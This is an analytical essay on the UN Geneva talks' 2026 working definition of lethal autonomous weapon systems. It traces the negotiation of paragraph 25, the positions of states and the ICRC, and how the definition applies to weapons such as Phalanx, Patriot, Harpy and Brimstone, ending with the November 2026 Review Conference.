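Some participants in the Geneva talks therefore want them to cover decision-support software. They argue that the GGE's mandate already allows this because it refers to "emerging technologies in the area of" autonomous weapons. But states took years to reach even an informal description of autonomous weapons. According to a SIPRI essay, adding software that does not engage targets could reopen that question and take the talks "back to square one".

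This argument is about negotiating tactics and does not show that software recommending targets is safer than a weapon that selects its own. A better reason to keep the two apart is that they need different rules. Someone who reviews a list of names can be given more time and evidence, and can be required to record a reason for each approval. Those measures would not help with a drone that picks its target after losing its link, because only the people who decided what it should look for and where to send it can prevent a mistake.

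## The UN working definition of 2026, tested on the older weapons

On 4 September 2026, twelve years after the Geneva talks began, the GGE agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The description is paragraph 25 of the group's final report, which also contains provisions on human control, testing and accountability. Governments could later turn this material into a treaty or a voluntary code. Paragraph 25 identifies the weapons that the other paragraphs apply to. It prohibits nothing by itself, but governments that wanted to keep a weapon free of new rules had good reason to argue about its wording.

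The GGE works by consensus, and the 128 parties to the CCW include the United States, Russia and China, whose own definitions differed widely. China's 2018 definition covers only weapons that learn and that nobody can stop, while the American definition covers Phalanx.

### The rolling text

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, organised three years of negotiation around a "rolling text", a single draft that the chair kept revising. The definition changed often. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by a disarmament organisation, shows new versions of it on two consecutive days in September 2025. The last three main versions differ as follows:

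| | 18 December 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts belong together | A "functionally integrated combination" | "Functionally integrated technological components" | Parts "operating together" |
| What the system does | Can identify, select and engage a target | The same | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target |
| Loss of life | Not in the opening sentence | Not in the opening sentence | In the opening sentence |
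| What takes a system out of the category | Nothing specific | People determine the specific target or group of targets | People determine the specific target or "specific group of targets" |

The word "identify" was in dispute for more than a year. In den Bosch dropped it in May 2025, leaving only "select" and "engage", and restored it in December. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets alone to qualify, a government could try to keep it out of the category by having a person do part of the identifying. Norway had wanted identification to be one of several alternatives, and called accepting a list in which every function is required "a big concession".

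The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), addressed this gap by specifying that a weapon still meets the definition if an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that a few observers thought this was not enough.

The dispute over "functionally integrated" was about weapons whose parts are in different places, such as a Patriot battery. Russia wanted the definition to cover such systems, according to the machine-made transcript of the 31 August debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Israel feared that "functionally" would extend the definition to every outside source of information a weapon relies on, and preferred "integral". The United States said the phrase "really doesn't work for us" and wanted the text to make clear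 that the whole system, not each component, identifies the target. In den Bosch settled on "operating together".

### The dispute over "lethal"

The GGE's mandate covers lethal weapons, but delegates disagreed about whether the definition should explain "lethal". At the August session, Russia wanted to add "causing death to a person", because otherwise the text would also cover attacks that only damaged buildings or equipment. The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force". China wanted to limit the category to systems designed to kill people.

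France and Austria replied that the law of war has no concept of lethality. Norway made the more practical objection that if a weapon counted only when somebody died, nobody could classify it until after it had been fired. It also objected to a test based on design, because most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, such as a blast, that can serve several purposes. The Harpy's designers, for example, could say that they built it to destroy radars, even though an attack on a radar could also kill its crew.

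In den Bosch also resisted "designed to", suggesting that the CCW's incendiary weapons protocol, which uses the phrase "primarily designed", was a poor model. India, which favoured "designed to", conceded that "primarily" had caused disputes but thought "designed to" alone would not.

The supporters of the word "lethal" got part of what they wanted, because the adopted sentence describes a system capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

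### What paragraph 25 covers

The opening sentence describes a combination of one or more weapons and technological components. It must be able to identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Three sub-paragraphs qualify this. In the draft that delegates debated on 31 August, they had the following content:

- Sub-paragraph (a) has two sentences. A system still counts if a person has designed or programmed "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". It does not count when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets.
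- Sub-paragraph (b) keeps a system in the category even if people use it in a way that kills nobody, for example to destroy equipment.
- Sub-paragraph (c) leaves states free to modify the description later and to include or exclude types of weapon.

Sub-paragraph (a), which used the phrase "specific group of targets", caused the most difficulty. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that armed forces usually define a group of targets by its characteristics. If "all tanks" were a specific group, the second sentence would cancel the first, and the definition would cover very little. Switzerland gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over a long period. The ICRC, Brazil, Norway and Austria wanted to change the phrase to "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each object in the group. Russia accepted the original phrase but rejected this change.

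Delegates had written the exclusion to exempt fire-and-forget missiles, which reach their targets quickly. Brazil pointed out that a drone sent after one specific target might search for hours or days while conditions around that target change. It proposed that people must also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland and Nigeria supported this, and Norway and Peru were interested. In den Bosch did not take up the proposal when explaining the paragraph on 4 September.

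### The chair's recorded reading

Hours before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch read out the understandings it had worked from, according to a United Nations transcript. The main one was that the definition depends on capability: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The group had considered but not adopted tests based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

The words "is capable of" also apply to the phrase about loss of life, so a weapon that could kill falls within the definition even if its users fire it only at empty vehicles. The phrase therefore excludes very little, because almost any weapon with bullets or explosives can kill someone. It would exclude Fortem's drone, which catches other drones in a net, but not Phalanx, whose rounds can hit a crewed aircraft.

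In den Bosch then explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category and the machine selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon stays within the definition. This answers Pakistan's objection. "Tanks" is a category, while the eight tanks a pilot has seen on a certain road are a specific group.

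The capability test applies to the machine, but the exclusion in sub-paragraph (a) depends on what people do in a particular attack. A Phalanx in manual mode has the capability, because it could select and engage targets by itself if someone turned a switch, but it falls outside the definition when an operator approves the target. The same gun can therefore move in and out of the category within hours. That is workable for rules about how to use weapons, but it would be a poor basis for a ban on owning them.

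The chair's explanation also has limited legal weight because In den Bosch gave it orally. When the chair asked whether any delegation wanted to speak, only Türkiye did, and it began by saying it would not talk about paragraph 25. The other delegations' silence does not mean they agreed, but a government that later claimed "all tanks" was a specific group would have to explain why it had not objected at the time.

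### Türkiye, the United States and the Red Cross

Türkiye, whose arms industry makes the Kargu-2 drone, attached many conditions to its consent. It accepted the elements as a technical reference that creates no new legal obligations. It reads "must" in the text as meaning only duties that a state already has, and it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks. It called paragraph 25 purely descriptive. It also stated that human control need not be constant or direct, and that a weapon may act by itself within limits a person has authorised, including to navigate and protect itself. It said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

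These reservations remove most of the definition's consequences for Türkiye without changing the definition itself. Türkiye could agree that a drone was a LAWS and still say that this created no new duty.

Sari notes that a US paper of September 2025, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, analysed these systems as weapons that apply force. That separates them from software that only recommends targets to a person. In August 2026 the United States also asked delegates to distinguish a target's characteristics from the criteria that the weapon applies. For example, a tank's designers determine its shape, while the weapon's programmers determine how closely an object must match that shape before the weapon attacks. The American delegate thought the phrase "characteristics thereof" in sub-paragraph (a) confused the two.

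The ICRC was more worried about omissions from the rest of the text than about the definition. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written about the July draft, called the definition "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it, but asked for two more rules. One would prohibit LAWS that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the remaining systems to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts had contained a version of the second rule.

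The ICRC illustrates the reason with a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A machine that recognises buses would not detect the change. But a radar for guiding missiles is very unlikely to become civilian between launch and impact. The rule would leave Phalanx and Harpy largely unaffected, but it would prohibit a drone that searches for propane tanks, as investigators think the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia did.

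Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down". Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Both criticisms concern the whole report. The definition changed less, since the chair's interpretation removed most of the effect of the words about loss of life.

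### Sari's objections

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Sari first objects to the phrase "operating together". Sari compares it with the older "functionally integrated", which covered only parts that a weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the older wording excluded the station. But In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms they interpreted in different ways.

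Sari doubts this. Engineers build a launcher to work with a particular missile, but parts of a network can operate together much more loosely. One sensor may detect a target today and another tomorrow, while software elsewhere checks the data and passes it to whichever weapon is nearest. Nobody could then say in advance which parts make up the weapon system. And because the definition depends on capability, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. States might have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon.

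The objection is stronger for sensors than for weather stations. A radar on another ship that supplies the track contributes to at least one of the three functions in paragraph 25, but a weather station contributes to none because it neither identifies nor selects a target. A government could also avoid a narrow definition by putting the software that selects targets in a separate vehicle, which is what worried Russia. Sari accepts that a broad definition is not necessarily a flaw.

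Sari's other objection concerns the three verbs. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), written about the June draft, Sari argues that people and the machine share the work of identifying targets as well as selecting them. If "identify" included the work people do before launch, no weapon would identify targets without human intervention, so none would meet the definition. Sari would therefore drop "identify" and let "select" cover the whole process.

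Sari supports the exclusion in sub-paragraph (a), however, because it matches what the law requires. An attacker has to verify a target, which Sari divides into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether that kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming the identity of the particular object. A commander can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that does not establish whether an object a sensor has just detected is a launcher. People can finish all four tasks before launch if they have chosen a specific target, but if they have chosen only a category, the weapon has to confirm the object's identity.

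With a Harpy, people decide that hostile radars are lawful targets and supply the library of signals, and the drone finds and attacks the radars. Sari's second example is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns before the strike what a type of target looks like, then searches for it with a camera. People again decide which type of target is lawful and the weapon finds it, but the SPICE-250 does more of the work because appearance is a less direct sign of military use than a radar signal.

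The June draft's rules on human control required "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari argues that if a person must make every legal assessment personally, no weapon that selects its own target could be lawful, since one of those assessments is possible only after launch. The requirement makes sense only if it means that a person has to answer for the assessment. Under that reading, a weapon could also be programmed to break off whenever civilians or their property might be affected, but it would then be much less useful in most wars.

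### Seven weapons and four definitions

The verdicts in the table are an interpretation made for this comparison, and no government or UN body has endorsed them. The American column uses Directive 3000.09, and the Chinese column uses the five characteristics of 2018, all of which a weapon must have to qualify. The BLU-108 is a canister, carried by the CBU-97 bomb, that releases four discs. "Doubtful" marks a verdict that could reasonably go either way.

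| Weapon | United States | ICRC | China | UN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | No: the directive leaves out mines | Yes: nobody picks the victim | No: it does not learn | Doubtful: reacting to a blow may not be identifying |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes, as a supervised weapon | Yes: the gun picks the track | No: the crew can stop it | Yes: "fast and inbound" is a category |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Yes, as a supervised weapon | Yes: the computer picks the track | No: the crew can stop it | Yes: "ballistic missile" is a category |
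| BLU-108 canister | Doubtful: it depends on what the pilot has selected | Probably: the discs pick the vehicles | No: it does not learn | Doubtful: it depends on what the pilot has identified |
| Harpy | Yes: the drone picks the radar | Yes, for the same reason | No: it does not learn | Yes: a list of radar types is a category |
| Brimstone in radar mode | Doubtful: the aircrew may have selected a group | Probably: the missile picks the tank | No: it does not learn | Doubtful: the aircrew may have identified a group |
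| Drone with learned terminal guidance | No: the pilot picks the target | No, for the same reason | No: a pilot flies it most of the way | No, as long as the pilot picks the target |

The contact mine is the only weapon here for which meeting the UN definition depends on the word "identify". A mine engages whatever strikes it, and in Moyes's terms the blow is its target profile. But it does not compare the ship with anything, so a government could argue that it identifies nothing. Against that argument, Chile stressed that the definition is not limited to systems with artificial intelligence, and the ICRC's proposed ban on LAWS triggered by "contact" with people would fit a simple mine well. China told the August session that the talks should leave out older weapons that international law already regulates. Mines would be an obvious candidate if states used sub-paragraph (c) to exclude a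 type of weapon.

Phalanx and Patriot are easier to classify. In automatic mode, their crews choose a category of target, and the computer determines which objects belong to it and when to fire. An operator who watches but does nothing has not intervened. The weapon may fall outside the definition if the crew has already identified, say, four particular missiles and switches to automatic only to engage them, because the crew has then chosen a specific group. This exception would end once the crew left the weapon running to engage any later targets.

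Norway said that some delegations wanted the definition to exclude close-in guns like Phalanx and some fire-and-forget munitions. Norway saw no harm in including them, saying they raise no particular concerns about human control. That claim is reasonable for a gun firing at missiles over open sea, but much less convincing for Patriot, which shot down a friendly F/A-18 in 2003.

Whether the BLU-108 meets the definition depends on the attack. On the ridge near Kirkuk in 2003, a ground controller had seen the armoured vehicles before calling in the bombs. That is very close to the chair's example of an identified formation, so the definition probably would not have covered the canisters. In Yemen, researchers found no armoured vehicles at any of the strike sites they documented. If the pilots had seen none either, they had no specific group in mind, and the definition would have applied.

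That is arguably the right result, since the extra rules would apply to the pilot who knows less. But it depends on the pilot's own account of what was on the ground. Brazil aimed its amendment on time and circumstances at longer searches, but it would also have helped here, because a tractor could drive into the column while the bomb was falling.

The Brimstone missile raises the same question. Aircrew who watch a tank column and then fire missiles at it have identified a group, but if they draw a box on the map and let the missiles attack any armoured vehicle inside it, they have chosen a category. Under the chair's reading, a group is specific only if someone has identified those tanks in particular. The American directive doesn't explain what makes a group specific, so it leaves more room for argument.

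The drone with learned guidance is the newest weapon in the table and fits the four definitions least, because a pilot chooses the target vehicle. A US Senate bill on govinfo defines semi-autonomous weapons almost as the directive does, and explicitly includes weapons that acquire, track and identify potential targets by themselves. Learned recognition therefore makes no difference under American policy as long as a person selects the target.

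The UN definition is less firm on this point because it starts from capability. If the drone's software could also choose a target, as Azhnyuk thinks possible, the drone would have all three functions in paragraph 25. It would then fall outside the category only in attacks where the pilot used the lock. If the pilot sent it to find any truck on a road, it would be a LAWS for that flight.

The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, in the best-documented attack by a drone of this kind, is harder to classify. If the operator chose the propane tanks at one petrol station, they might count as a specific group, and the drone would fall outside the UN definition even though software made the final match. If the operator only sent the drone towards the station to attack whatever tanks it could recognise, the drone would probably fall inside the definition. Investigators know which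 kinds of object the software could attack, but not what the operator intended, so the attack could fall inside or outside the definition.

Every entry in China's column is "no", yet China joined the consensus on a text that covers Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy. In August its delegate had asked the group to delete the first sentence of sub-paragraph (a), arguing that it might bring ordinary missiles into the category. China's acceptance of the report is a real move away from its 2018 definition, but it commits China to little while the text has no legal force.

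### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. The GGE had recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide how to continue the work. The conference gave the group a mandate to develop an instrument on LAWS in 2027 and 2028, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The conference did not decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the group is to recommend which.

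The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate had said that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, thought LAWS could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Russia nevertheless welcomed the GGE's report. Agreeing on a definition of LAWS did not commit it to any position on how to regulate them.

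Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. At the September meeting, Austria had warned that another mandate for discussion would not settle the issues the GGE had left open. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests that a large majority of the parties support a binding instrument, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting one or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. The number made little difference under the consensus rule, because a few opponents could block a treaty mandate.

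Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026) is less impressed in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, and the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, under which the GGE had only to formulate elements. But the GGE must now elaborate an instrument without knowing whether it will be binding, which is difficult because governments accept wording in a voluntary code that they would oppose in a treaty.

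Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did with cluster munitions. They would probably get stricter rules that way, but without the United States and Russia, whose delegates accepted paragraph 25 partly because it did not bind them. If the talks stay in the CCW, the definition may change again. Norway expects the wording to be easier to narrow later than to broaden, and sub-paragraph (c) allows either.
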